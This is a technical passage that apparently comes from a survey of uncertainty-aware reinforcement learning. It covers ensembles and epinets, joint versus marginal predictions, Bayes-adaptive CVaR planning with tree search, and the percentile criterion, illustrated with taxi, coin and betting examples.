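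Hoel and colleagues used unfamiliar traffic to test an ensemble that predicted only average returns. They raised the maximum speed of crossing cars from 15 to 25 metres per second and started the truck where it had a clear view. Without a threshold on the members' disagreement, collisions rose sharply as the cars got faster. A strict threshold reduced collisions almost to zero, but more episodes ended with the truck still waiting. This is good evidence that disagreement can detect one kind of unfamiliar situation. But the threshold would miss a case like ±1 and ±3, because it compares only the members' averages.

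### Asking for help

The basic method of building an ensemble has changed little. Li, Yu and colleagues' 2026 controller for self-driving cars still uses the bootstrap and prior functions. Other recent papers use the uncertainty estimates in new ways. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues (2025) use them to choose which past experiences an agent should learn from again. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) uses them to decide when a driving agent in training should ask an expert for advice.

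Their agent has several sets of quantile outputs, called heads, each trained on a different part of the data. In the best version, epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the heads' CVaRs, averaged over all actions. For the members with quantiles ±1 and ±3, this variance is 1 at α = 0.5, so it detects their disagreement about risk. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variance of the lower quantiles for the action the agent intends to take. However, all the heads share the network that processes the camera and laser data, so they will also share its mistakes.

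If either uncertainty is high compared with recent values, a rule-based expert takes over for five steps. The agent must then drive for five steps before the expert can take over again. On junctions it had not seen in training, the agent completed 74 per cent of drives in moderately dense traffic, compared with 67 per cent for a single quantile network. In the densest traffic, the figures were 61 and 55 per cent. These results come from only three training runs per method.

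When the expert helped for only one step at a time, the agent did no better than the single network. How long the expert helped therefore mattered at least as much as the uncertainty estimates. Abouelazm and colleagues did not compare their agent with one that asked for help at random, so it is unclear how much the estimates contributed. The threshold also changes with recent experience. In a region where everything is unfamiliar, uncertainty would be high at every step, so the threshold would rise and the agent would stop treating most of those situations as unusual.

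## Predicting one outcome and predicting many together

Averaging an ensemble's members into one forecast for a single outcome hides the disagreement between them. Suppose one coin is fair, and a trick coin has either two heads or two tails with equal probability. Both coins have a 50 per cent chance of landing tails on the first toss, but the probability of ten tails in a row is 1/1024 for the fair coin and 1/2 for the trick coin. A forecast for several outcomes together can therefore show whether the uncertainty behind it is aleatoric or epistemic, which a forecast for a single outcome can't.

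### One toss and ten tosses

A marginal predictive distribution gives the probability of each possible outcome for one input. A joint predictive distribution gives the probability of every combination of outcomes y₁, …, y_τ for τ inputs x₁, …, x_τ. An agent with a posterior over models M computes it as:

P(y₁, …, y_τ) = E_M[P(y₁ | x₁, M) × … × P(y_τ | x_τ, M)]

The outcomes are independent within each model, but averaging over the models makes them dependent. If the trick coin lands tails once, it must have two tails, so the next toss will also be tails. The fair coin still has a 50% chance of landing tails on the next toss, whatever it landed on before.

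| Result of two tosses | Fair coin | Trick coin |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 0 |
| Two tails | 1/4 | 1/2 |

If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the covariance between the two tosses is 0 for the fair coin and 0.25 for the trick coin. In general, the covariance between two outcomes for the same input is Var(E[Y | M]), the epistemic term in the law of total variance. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) therefore measures a model's epistemic uncertainty by the correlation the model predicts between two answers to the same question.

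The link between outcomes matters to a risk-averse agent that has to commit to a choice for some time. The taxi's uncertain and known-chance routes both have an overall crash chance of 2.5 per cent, so for a single drive the CVaR of the mixed distribution at α = 0.05 is −40 for both. If the taxi must commit to one route for ten drives, the expected total is 75 for both, but the CVaR of the total is about −53 for the known-chance route and −260 for the uncertain one, because if the uncertain route is dangerous, it is dangerous on every drive. An agent that multiplied its single-drive forecasts together would get about −53 for both.

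### What accurate joint predictions guarantee

Joint log-loss scores a joint prediction P̂ against the outcomes that occur:

loss = −ln P̂(y₁, …, y_τ)

With τ = 1, this is the ordinary log-loss used to train classifiers. Suppose one forecaster treats the trick coin as fair and another knows it is a trick coin. For one toss, each has a loss of 0.69. For ten tosses, the mistaken forecaster has a loss of 6.93, while the other's loss is still 0.69.

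Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, examined which decisions such accuracy supports. They measure the agent's error as d_τ, the average amount by which its joint log-loss exceeds that of the exact Bayesian posterior. Their most general result covers any decision whose reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the action and the τ outcomes. An agent that picks the action with the highest expected reward under its own joint prediction falls short of what the exact posterior would allow by at most:

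√(2 d_τ)

An error of 0.005 therefore leads to a loss of at most 0.1. The guarantee is much weaker for a risk-averse agent, because CVaR can magnify an error in a probability by up to 1/α, which raises the bound to √(2 d_τ)/α. At α = 0.05, the error must be 400 times smaller for the same guarantee.

Marginal predictions are enough when the reward depends on a single outcome, but they can fail when it depends on several outcomes jointly, even if every marginal is perfect. Wen and colleagues give the example of a service that recommends two films to a viewer of unknown type and wants the viewer to enjoy at least one.

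| Film | Chance that type 1 enjoys it | Chance that type 2 enjoys it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Films C and D have the best averages, but about 13 per cent of viewers would dislike both. Nearly everyone would like at least one of films A and B.

Marginal predictions also fail when an agent must choose what to try. Suppose it can toss any of K coins and earns a point for each head. One is a trick coin and the rest are fair. The agent should toss the trick coin first, keep it if it shows heads, and otherwise use a fair one. An agent with only marginal predictions can't tell the coins apart, so it needs a number of tosses proportional to K to find the trick coin.

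Even an agent scored only on marginal predictions may need joint information. Wen and colleagues prove this for agents that update their parameters after each observation without going back to old data. If such an agent recorded only "50 per cent" for a coin, it couldn't work out how far to change its forecast after the next toss. To predict almost perfectly over time, the agent must retain in its parameters nearly all the information from past data about the joint distribution of future outcomes.

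The paper also bounds the regret of an agent that chooses among K actions, meaning the reward it loses compared with always taking the best one. The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling: it draws a plausible environment at random and takes the action that would be best there. If its joint predictions over τ steps have an error of at most ε, its total regret after T steps is at most:

√(½ K T ln K) + (K/√(2τ) + √(2ε)) T

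The square-root term accounts for what the agent loses while learning, and its average per step shrinks over time. The other terms don't shrink with experience. With ten actions, K/√(2τ) falls to 0.1 per step only when τ reaches 5,000. The theorem gives an upper limit, so far fewer outcomes may be enough in practice, but it doesn't by itself justify the batches of ten that later experiments used.

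### Epistemic neural networks

An ordinary classifier outputs only marginal predictions. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives the network an extra input z, called the epistemic index, which the agent draws at random. To make a joint prediction, the agent holds z fixed while it predicts every outcome in the batch and multiplies the probabilities. It repeats this for many values of z and averages the products.

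Their example is a drawing that could show a rabbit or a duck. If the network gives each label a probability of 50 per cent for every value of z, the drawing is ambiguous. If it predicts "rabbit" for positive z and "duck" for negative z, more data should settle the question. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) explains that an ensemble is a special case in which z selects the member.

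Large ensembles are expensive, so Osband and colleagues designed the epinet, a small network that attaches to an existing one:

f(x, z) = μ(x) + σ_L(φ(x), z) + σ_P(φ(x), z)

Here μ is the large base network, φ(x) stands for its internal features, σ_L is a small trained network, and σ_P is a fixed random network that works like the prior functions used in ensembles. The agent runs the base network once, then reruns only the small networks for different values of z.

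The epinet trains on ordinary marginal log-loss, so its useful joint predictions come largely from the fixed random part. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure approaches the exact posterior as the dimension of z increases. They do not prove this for deep networks.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, attaching an epinet to a trained image classifier called a ResNet gave far better joint log-loss than an ensemble of 100 ResNets, although the whole system had fewer parameters than two of them. The epinet hardly changed the classifier's marginal predictions. But the ensemble's members differed only in their random starting weights, so without a comparison against 100 members with prior functions, it's unclear how much of the gain came from the epinet's design. On a smaller benchmark, the epinet did compare well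 with ensembles that had prior functions.

### The Neural Testbed

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) introduced that benchmark. Each problem uses a randomly generated neural network to set the probabilities of two labels at every point on a plane. A learner trains on 1 to 1,000 labelled points and then predicts the labels of new ones. Since the true probabilities are known, the benchmark can measure how far each prediction lies from them.

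| Method | Accuracy | Error for one label | Error for ten labels together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 79.2% | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 79.6% | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The plain ensemble barely outperformed a single network, even for ten labels. Adding prior functions cut the joint error by a quarter and left the marginal error almost unchanged. Langevin sampling, which approximates the posterior by adding noise during training, did best but needed orders of magnitude more computation.

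Osband and colleagues then gave the learners a choice of 1,000 actions and let them use Thompson sampling for 50,000 steps. They left out Langevin sampling because it was too slow. Learners with better joint predictions had lower regret, while the quality of marginal predictions was not significantly correlated with regret. This is good evidence that joint predictions help an agent explore when it seeks a high average reward, but no agent in the experiment was risk-averse. The problems are also artificial, and *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) treats the benchmark as a "sanity check", as its designers do.

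### How many outcomes a test needs

Wang (2020), in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*, also wanted researchers to test predicted correlations, but considered joint log-likelihood a poor test because in practice it depended almost entirely on marginal scores, according to a passage quoted by Wen and colleagues. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, show how this can happen. Suppose a bag holds 1,000 coins, each with its own unknown bias. If a test tosses ten coins picked at random, with replacement, the chance that any coin appears twice is only about 4 per cent. If none does, an agent scores as well as a perfect one even if it treats all tosses as independent.

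The problem grows quickly with the number of input dimensions. In a simple classification task with five dimensions, the losses of the optimal agent and one that always predicted 50 per cent differed by less than a factor of two, even with 10,000 outcomes.

Osband and colleagues address this with dyadic sampling, in which the tester picks two inputs at random and fills a batch of ten by repeatedly choosing one of the two. A test with only one input would pass an agent that believes all the coins in the bag share the same bias. With two inputs, batches of ten were enough to separate good agents from bad ones, even in high dimensions. The methods' joint scores on ten real datasets had a correlation of 0.94 with their scores on the artificial problems.

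The method is a shortcut, and its designers concede that an agent could do well on pairs of inputs and badly on larger sets. An agent could also exploit the exact repetition of inputs, so *Epistemic Neural Networks* reran the ImageNet comparison with randomly cropped and flipped copies of each photograph, and the epinet still performed best.

Real datasets pose a harder problem because they usually contain one label per image, which the test copies to every repeat. The repeats therefore always agree, like flips of a trick coin that always lands the same way. Suppose half of all people would call a drawing a rabbit, and a batch contains five copies labelled "rabbit". A forecaster who wrongly attributes the uncertainty to missing data has a loss of 0.69, while one who recognises that the drawing is ambiguous has a loss of 3.47. This matters little for ImageNet, where people nearly always agree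 on the label. At a pedestrian crossing, where the same scene can end in different ways, the test would favour the wrong forecaster.

### Learning from pairs of answers

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) explains that a learner with one label per image can't distinguish a set of ambiguous images from a mixture of two clear-cut kinds that it fails to tell apart. Several independent labels per image would let it make this distinction.

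Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model on pairs of answers to the same question and give it one answer while it predicts the other. The extra answer doesn't help if the model's probabilities are already correct, so the size of any change in the prediction measures the model's epistemic uncertainty. They prove that a model which uses the extra answer whenever it helps can supply valid confidence intervals for the true probabilities, and they report better estimates than existing methods on ambiguous images, artificial language data and navigation tasks.

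To separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty by predicting pairs, a model needs training data with two real outcomes for each input. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* proves that a model trained to predict pairs from only one real answer per input can estimate total uncertainty but can't divide it into the two kinds. A taxi can't replay a crossing to see what else the pedestrian might have done, but a simulator could supply the second outcome by restarting from the same state.

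### Sequence models and language models

If a model predicts a series one observation at a time, its epistemic uncertainty can be measured by having it continue the series many times. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers, the type of network behind language models, on series whose order carries no information. Suppose the taxi's uncertainty about a road's average journey time has variance 20, and single trips vary around that average with variance 25. The forecast for the next trip has variance 45, which can't be split into its two sources from that forecast alone. But if the model generates many long series of imaginary trips, the averages of those series have a variance of about 20, because the randomness of single trips averages out within each series.

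Mittal and colleagues report that this method beat one-step prediction both at choosing actions and at choosing which data to collect. The method relies on the model updating its predictions coherently as the data it generates are added to its input. They found that transformers designed to ignore the order of observations don't guarantee coherent updating and can perform worse than standard ones.

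Sampling a language model repeatedly doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty if each answer comes from a separate conversation, because the answers are then independent draws from one distribution, like tosses of a fair coin. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) finds that existing methods for generated text often conflate the two uncertainties and need repeated runs of the large model. It proposes using small draft models to estimate the large model's epistemic uncertainty instead.

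Researchers have also used epistemic networks in two projects that aimed to learn from fewer labels rather than to avoid bad outcomes. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) uses an epinet to choose which texts people should label. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind train Gemma language models on human preferences, using an epistemic network to model uncertainty about the reward. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched the results of offline training with 200,000. They expect a thousandfold reduction at larger scale, but this is an extrapolation. The measured gain came from several changes together, including updating the models continuously during data collection, so it doesn't show how much the epistemic network contributed.

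Checking the estimates is difficult at this scale. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses an approximation based on variance because mutual information is impractical to compute for language models. The true probability of the next word is also unknown, so *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) measures a model's error by its distance from a stronger model's predictions. This method misses any error that both models share.

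## Risk aversion for an agent that learns as it acts

If the taxi crashes on its first trip along an unfamiliar route, it learns something about that route and can avoid it afterwards. A good plan for many trips therefore says what the taxi will do after each thing it might observe. A risk-averse agent has to judge the whole plan by its worst outcomes, taking into account what the taxi would learn along the way.

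### Adding the history to the state

A Bayes-adaptive MDP adds the agent's history h, everything it has done and observed so far, to the state. Since the history determines the posterior, the new state records both where the agent is and what it believes. To find the chance of moving from s to s′ after action a, the agent averages over the candidate transition functions T, weighted by the posterior:

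T⁺((s, h), a, (s′, h′)) = ∫ T(s, a, s′) P(T | h) dT

Here h′ is the old history with a and s′ added. The taxi's uncertain route has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous route causes a crash on a quarter of drives. The formula gives a 2.5 per cent chance of a crash on the first drive. The chance on the second drive is 1.9 per cent if the first was safe and 25 per cent if it ended in a crash.

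Although the agent doesn't know its environment, it knows this larger process completely, so it can plan what to learn as well as what to do. An agent that maximises expected return in the larger process explores only when it expects the information to add more return over the remaining steps than it gives up by exploring.

Rigter and colleagues replace the expected return with the CVaR of the total return. A run can go badly because the agent is in a bad environment or because it is unlucky in a good one. The return distribution of the larger process includes both kinds of run. The objective therefore extends the CVaR of the mixed distribution to policies that respond to what the agent learns.

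### One budget for ignorance and bad luck

Rigter and colleagues make this precise with the imaginary opponent from the dual form of CVaR. The opponent may multiply the prior probability of each model by a factor δ, and the probability of each transition within that model by a factor ξ. For every model and every possible history, the product of the factors has a limit:

δ × ξ₁ × ξ₂ × … × ξ_H ≤ 1/α

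At α = 0.05 the limit is 20. On the uncertain route, the opponent could use a factor of 10 to make the dangerous model certain, which leaves a factor of 2 to raise the crash chance in that model from 25 to 50 per cent. It could also use a factor of 5 to raise the dangerous model's probability to 50 per cent and a factor of 4 to make a crash certain in that model. Both choices give an overall crash probability of 50 per cent.

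The agent plans against this opponent by treating the problem as a game played in turns. The state gets a third entry, y, which starts at α. After the agent chooses an action, the opponent multiplies the probability of each next state by a factor of at most 1/y. The game then moves to one of those states, and y is multiplied by that state's factor. When y reaches 1, the opponent can no longer change the probabilities.

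### Six bets

In Rigter and colleagues' betting game, the agent starts with 10 and plays six rounds. In each round it stakes 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10, up to what it has, and wins or loses that amount. The return is the money it has at the end. The chance of winning is the same in every round, but the agent doesn't know what it is.

The prior for that chance is a beta distribution with parameters 10/11 and 1/11, which act like counts of past wins and losses. The average chance of winning is 10/11, but the true chance could be very different. Under the prior, the probability is about 65 per cent that the agent would lose fewer than one round in a hundred, and 7 per cent that it would lose more often than it wins.

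One of the planners in the comparison also optimises CVaR, but treats the average probability as the true one. Both it and the Bayes-adaptive planner assign probability 1/11 to losing the first round. Because each loss is evidence of a bad game, the Bayes-adaptive planner raises its estimate for the next round to 12/22 after one loss and 23/33 after two, while the other planner keeps its estimate at 1/11.

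| Losses in a row | Probability with the average model | Probability with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 0.075% | 3.5% |
| 6 | 0.00006% | 1.9% |

Under the prior, three straight losses are common enough to account for all of the worst 3 per cent of runs, so at α = 0.03 the opponent can make all three losses certain within its budget. In the average model, it can make the first loss certain but raise the chance of a second to only 28 per cent. The average-probability planner therefore judges betting favourable even after a loss, when the true chance of losing again is 55 per cent.

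Rigter and colleagues tested the planners over 2,000 episodes and drew a new chance of winning from the prior for each episode. At α = 0.03, the average-probability planner had a CVaR of 0.00, so at least 3 per cent of its episodes ended with no money. Their Bayes-adaptive planner had a CVaR of 9.98.

It did so by almost never betting. Its average return was 10.00, compared with 59.36 for a Bayes-adaptive planner that maximised expected return. But no betting plan can have a CVaR above 10 at this α, because runs that begin with three losses fill the tail, and after three losses the odds stay against the agent for the rest of the game.

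### Searching the game

The number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the opponent can choose from a continuous range of factors. Rigter and colleagues therefore use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. The tree alternates between the agent's actions, the opponent's factors and chance. At each chance node, the search computes the posterior given the history, then draws the next state from the probabilities the opponent has altered.

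Since the tree can't include every possible move by the opponent, the search adds moves gradually. To choose each new move, it fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the results so far and picks a move that is likely to hurt the agent. The agent runs 100,000 simulations before its first action and 25,000 before each later one. Even after 100,000 visits to one of the opponent's nodes, the search would have tried only about ten moves there.

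In the second test, a car crossed a map with four types of road and had to learn their travel times. A highway section takes 1, 2 or 18 units of time, while a lane section takes 7, 7 or 8. Under the prior, each type of road has a one in six chance of being slow, so the average time is 4.25 for a highway section and about 7.2 for a lane section. After one slow highway section, the highway's estimated average rises to 8.3, and the car can then change its route. Reaching the destination adds 80 to the return.

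The table gives each planner's CVaR at the α it was optimising. The risk-neutral planner appears for comparison.

| Planner | Betting, α = 0.03 | Betting, α = 0.2 | Driving, α = 0.03 | Driving, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-adaptive tree search | 9.98 | 20.09 | 23.51 | 27.76 |
| Value iteration over histories | 10.00 | 20.77 | Not run | Not run |
| CVaR with average probabilities | 0.00 | 19.33 | 20.65 | 20.42 |
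| Policy gradient | 2.90 | 19.85 | 23.92 | 24.70 |
| Risk-neutral tree search | 0.00 | 17.07 | 5.56 | 21.46 |

In the betting game at α = 0.2, the differences among the risk-averse planners are too small to mean much, because the standard errors are about 1. The advantage of tracking ignorance is clearer in the road task, where the average-probability planner did no better at α = 0.2 than the planner that ignored risk. The policy gradient method, which improves a policy by small steps, did well in some columns of the results table and badly in others. Rigter and colleagues think it got stuck at local optima.

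Value iteration, which works through all the histories, took 8,620 seconds on the betting game. The tree search took 18 seconds per episode at α = 0.03 and 79 at α = 0.2, which Rigter and colleagues count as a substantial saving. But value iteration only has to run once, so it would take less total time after about 480 episodes at the smaller α and 110 at the larger. Value iteration was too slow for the driving task, where the tree search needed over three minutes per episode and the policy gradient method needed about ten hours of training.

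With too little computation, this kind of agent can take too much risk, because a search that misses the opponent's best moves makes risky actions look safer than they are. When the search picked the opponent's moves at random, the driving agent's CVaR at α = 0.03 fell from 23.51 to 16.06, even with twice as many simulations.

### An error in the game's theory

Rigter and colleagues also claimed that solving the game exactly gives the policy with the best CVaR. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) refuted this claim and similar claims made in several other papers. The budget y gives the correct CVaR for a policy fixed in advance, but the method can fail when the agent chooses its actions based on y.

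Suppose the taxi meets roadworks on half of all mornings, and on clear mornings its return is 10. At the roadworks it can take a side street that always returns 6, or a tunnel that returns 0 or 20 with equal probability. At α = 0.5, the policy of taking the side street has a CVaR of 6, which is the best possible, while the policy of taking the tunnel has a CVaR of 5.

In the game, the opponent first sets the probability of roadworks, and the agent sees how much of the budget is left before it picks a road. If the opponent makes roadworks certain, it can no longer affect the tunnel, so the agent takes the tunnel and averages 10. If the opponent leaves the probability at one half, the agent takes the side street and averages 8 over all mornings. The opponent does best by setting the probability at about 71 per cent, which gives the game a value of 7.1. No real policy achieves this value, because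 the real taxi has no opponent to watch and must settle on one road.

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) proved that such a calculation can overstate a policy's CVaR but never understate it. They also found an environment where no single policy of this kind is optimal for every starting α, and advise training a separate policy for each level of risk aversion. Hau and colleagues note that methods that track the reward so far, instead of the opponent's budget, don't have this problem.

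The scores in the table are still valid, because they come from returns the agents actually received. But value iteration relies on the same faulty step, so a score close to its 20.77 is weak evidence that the tree search was near the optimum.

### Applying the risk measure at every step

Planning with the CVaR of the total return can also lead an agent to change its plan partway through. Suppose clear mornings return 30 instead of 10. The worst half of mornings are then exactly those with roadworks, so before setting out the taxi prefers the tunnel, which averages 10, to the side street's 6. If it reaches the roadworks and recalculates CVaR at α = 0.5 from there, the tunnel's value is 0, so it switches to the side street.

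To keep to the original plan, the taxi has to remember that the morning has already gone badly. In the game, y rises to 1 at the roadworks, so the taxi maximises its average return from there.

An agent that applies the measure at every step avoids this inconsistency because it judges each decision by the same rule, no matter when it considers that decision. Rigter explains that the best policy then depends only on the current state. In the example, the agent plans to take the side street and does so. Being consistent makes the average of its worst mornings 4 points worse.

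Bayesian risk MDPs use this step-by-step approach for ignorance. Let θ stand for an unknown model. In *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, the value of a state is:

V(s) = max over a: CVaR_α over θ of { r_θ(s, a) + γ E_θ[V(s′)] }

The agent averages over the randomness within each model and applies CVaR only to the differences between models. It plans with a fixed posterior, acts for an episode, then updates the posterior and plans again. Its plan therefore doesn't account for the value of what it might learn from an action, unlike a plan in a Bayes-adaptive MDP.

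The paper's main theorem describes how this agent's pessimism fades. For a fixed policy and a large amount of data N, the agent underestimates the true value by an average amount that shrinks as 1/√N. If the agent has visited a state n times, and the value of the next state has a standard deviation of σ, that state contributes an average shortfall of about:

γ × σ × k(α) / √n, where k(α) = φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α

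φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor k is 0.80 at α = 0.5 and 2.06 at α = 0.05. With σ = 10 minutes, α = 0.05 and almost no discounting, the shortfall is about 4 minutes after 25 visits and 2 minutes after 100. Shortfalls from later states add to it.

The agent can still be too optimistic, because random error in its estimates shrinks at the same rate as its pessimism. For a single step, the estimate would exceed the truth about 2 per cent of the time at α = 0.05 and 21 per cent of the time at α = 0.5. The theorem also requires visits to every state to grow in proportion to the total data, which won't happen for a road the agent avoids.

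The exponential objective of Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, which has the form of smooth ambiguity aversion, instead uses each model's expected return over the whole run. When the aversion to ignorance is mild, the objective is close to the overall mean return minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the models' expected returns. This variance is the epistemic term in the law of total variance.

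### What a risk-averse agent will pay to know

Suppose the taxi will make one drive, and an inspector offers to report whether the uncertain route is dangerous. That route returns 10 without a crash and −90 with one, while the safe route always returns 5. The table shows the best CVaR the taxi can achieve with and without the report. A fixed fee lowers CVaR by the amount of the fee, so the taxi should pay at most the difference between the two CVaRs.

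| α | Best CVaR without the report | Best CVaR with a free report | Highest fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Moderate risk aversion makes the inspector's report more valuable, because without the report the taxi would be too cautious to use a route that is probably harmless. But at α = 0.1 or below, the worst runs are all ones in which the inspector reports danger and the taxi takes the safe route, as it would have done without the report, so it won't pay even a small fee to learn whether a better route is safe.

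The result is different if the taxi has no route it knows is safe. Suppose exactly one of two roads is dangerous, with the same crash chance as before, and the taxi can't tell which. A risk-neutral agent would give up as much as 12.5 to find out. An agent with α = 0.05 would give up as much as 100, because without that information its worst runs are all crashes. Risk aversion therefore makes information more valuable when it can prevent a disaster, but can make it worthless when the agent already has a safe choice.

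The taxi may also have to learn by driving, which exposes it to the danger it is trying to measure. Suppose it takes the uncertain route until its first crash and the safe route after that. At α = 0.2, this plan beats always taking the safe route if the taxi will make at least 16 drives, because the worst fifth of runs then includes enough harmless ones to offset the crashes. At α = 0.05, no number of drives is enough, because the taxi crashes within its first three drives in 5.8 per cent of runs.

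The betting game shows the same change. At α = 0.2, the tree search placed bets and averaged 46.84. At α = 0.03, it kept its 10 and so learned almost nothing about a game that was very probably in its favour.

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis similarly conclude from their grid experiment that a risk-averse agent explores only if it expects to gain much more from doing so. The evidence for this is weak, because aversion to ignorance made almost no difference there. The experiment showed more clearly that agents designed to seek risk explored too much and lost more reward.

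*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* adds randomness because an agent that always follows its best plan explores too little. In the one-step version of the problem, the agent draws about 1/α possible values for each action from the posterior and scores the action by roughly the lowest. At α = 1 it makes one draw, which is ordinary Thompson sampling. At α = 0.05 it uses about the lowest of twenty draws, so an unfamiliar action seldom looks best. The paper's upper limit on the reward lost while learning also grows roughly as 1/α.

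### The prior and the size of the problem

In Rigter and colleagues' experiments, the test environments were drawn from the agent's own prior, so that prior was always right. The results show that the agent plans well when its beliefs are sound, but the experiments didn't test how it performs when they are wrong.

The prior's strength matters as well as its average. If both of the prior's parameters in the betting game were ten times larger, the average chance of losing would still be 1/11, but the chance of three straight losses would fall from 3.5 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. An agent that used this prior in the original game would greatly underestimate its chance of ruin. Rigter adds that a completely uninformative prior is unlikely to give a meaningful measure of risk, and suggests that agents could learn their priors from experience of many related environments.

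Richer priors are also hard to compute with. Risk-neutral planners for Bayes-adaptive MDPs can draw one environment at the start of each simulation and use it throughout. The CVaR search can't, because it needs the averaged transition probabilities at every node to determine which moves the opponent may make. It therefore has to compute a posterior at each node, which rules out complex priors.

Rigter reports that the method was hard to scale beyond the toy problems in the paper. One possible remedy is to combine deep reinforcement learning with a learned way of updating beliefs, while keeping the CVaR of the total return as the objective. Another is to apply the risk measure at every step, so that the opponent has no budget to track between steps. But Rigter warns that what the agent achieves would then be very hard to interpret.

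## Policies that must do well in most plausible environments

Planning for everything an agent might learn takes a lot of computation, so many methods use a simpler approach. The agent computes a posterior over environments from the data it already has, then looks for one fixed policy that performs well in most of them.

### The percentile criterion

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied a precise version of this goal, called the percentile criterion. The agent looks for the policy π that allows the highest value of y in:

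P(E[Z | M, π] ≥ y) ≥ 1 − δ

The inner expectation is the policy's average return in model M, and the outer probability is the posterior probability over models. With δ = 0.05, the agent can be 95 per cent sure that the policy's average return is at least y, if its posterior is sound. The largest such y is the VaR at level δ of the policy's average return across models. It is the average return in the median model when δ is 0.5 and in the worst model when δ is 0.

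The criterion protects only against ignorance, as the CVaR over the models' expected returns does, because the agent first averages over each environment's randomness. The taxi's uncertain route has an expected return of 10 in the harmless model and −15 in the dangerous one. Its percentile value at δ = 0.05 is therefore −15, and the taxi prefers the safe route. The route with a known 2.5 per cent chance of a crash has a percentile value of 7.5 for every δ, and the taxi takes it.

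*Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (Xia and Pan, 2025) instead applies VaR to the random reward of one known environment. At a level of 0.02, the VaR of the known-chance route is −90, because the probability of a crash is greater than 0.02. Although both objectives use VaR, they lead to opposite choices about this route.

### Why the best policy is hard to find

Delage and Mannor proved that optimising the percentile criterion is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Part of the difficulty is that the policy is allowed to do badly in a fraction δ of the models, and the agent has to choose which ones. With 20 equally probable models and δ = 0.2, it can choose any four, which gives 4,845 possible choices. With 100 models and the same δ, there are more than 10²⁰.

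Dynamic programming, the usual shortcut for sequential problems, computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) use a small example to show how this method fails when the model is unknown. A process gives a reward of 1 per step and continues after each step with probability X, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The discount factor is 1/2. For a given X, the expected return is 1/(1 − X/2), which averages 1.386 over all values of X. A calculation that averages over X afresh at every step gives only 1.333. This is too low because a process that has already continued for several steps probably has a high X.

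Benyamine and colleagues then asked which risk measures over models work with dynamic programming. They considered measures that depend only on the distribution of returns and never fall when every return improves. Of these, only the worst case and the best case work if the environment is unknown but fixed. VaR and CVaR fail, as does the plain average, which works only if the environment changes at random between steps. The theorem applies only to calculations that store one value per ordinary state, so an agent could still add information to the state or improve its policy by gradient steps.

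### An approximation and an easy case

For transition probabilities with a Dirichlet prior, Delage and Mannor found an approximation. (A Dirichlet distribution describes uncertainty about a list of probabilities, and its parameters act like counts of past outcomes.) *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, gives the formula as:

F(π) = V̂ + γ² X̂ Q̂ V̂

V̂ is the policy's value under the posterior mean probabilities. X̂ counts the expected discounted visits to each state, and Q̂ combines those visits with the posterior covariance of the probabilities. The second term corrects for errors compounding over time. In the process with the unknown X, V̂ is 1.333 and the correction is 0.049, so F is 1.383, close to the true average of 1.386.

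F approximates the average over models, though, while the percentile value of that process at δ = 0.2 is 1.11. The two objectives favour similar policies only when the posterior is narrow. Delage and Mannor's error bound shows how much data this takes. The policy that maximises F falls short of the best percentile value by an amount of order:

1/√(δN*)

N* is the number of observations of the least-tried action in any state. Reducing δ from 0.2 to 0.05 takes four times as much data for the same bound. A single untried action removes the guarantee, and the approximation is least reliable where the agent has the least data.

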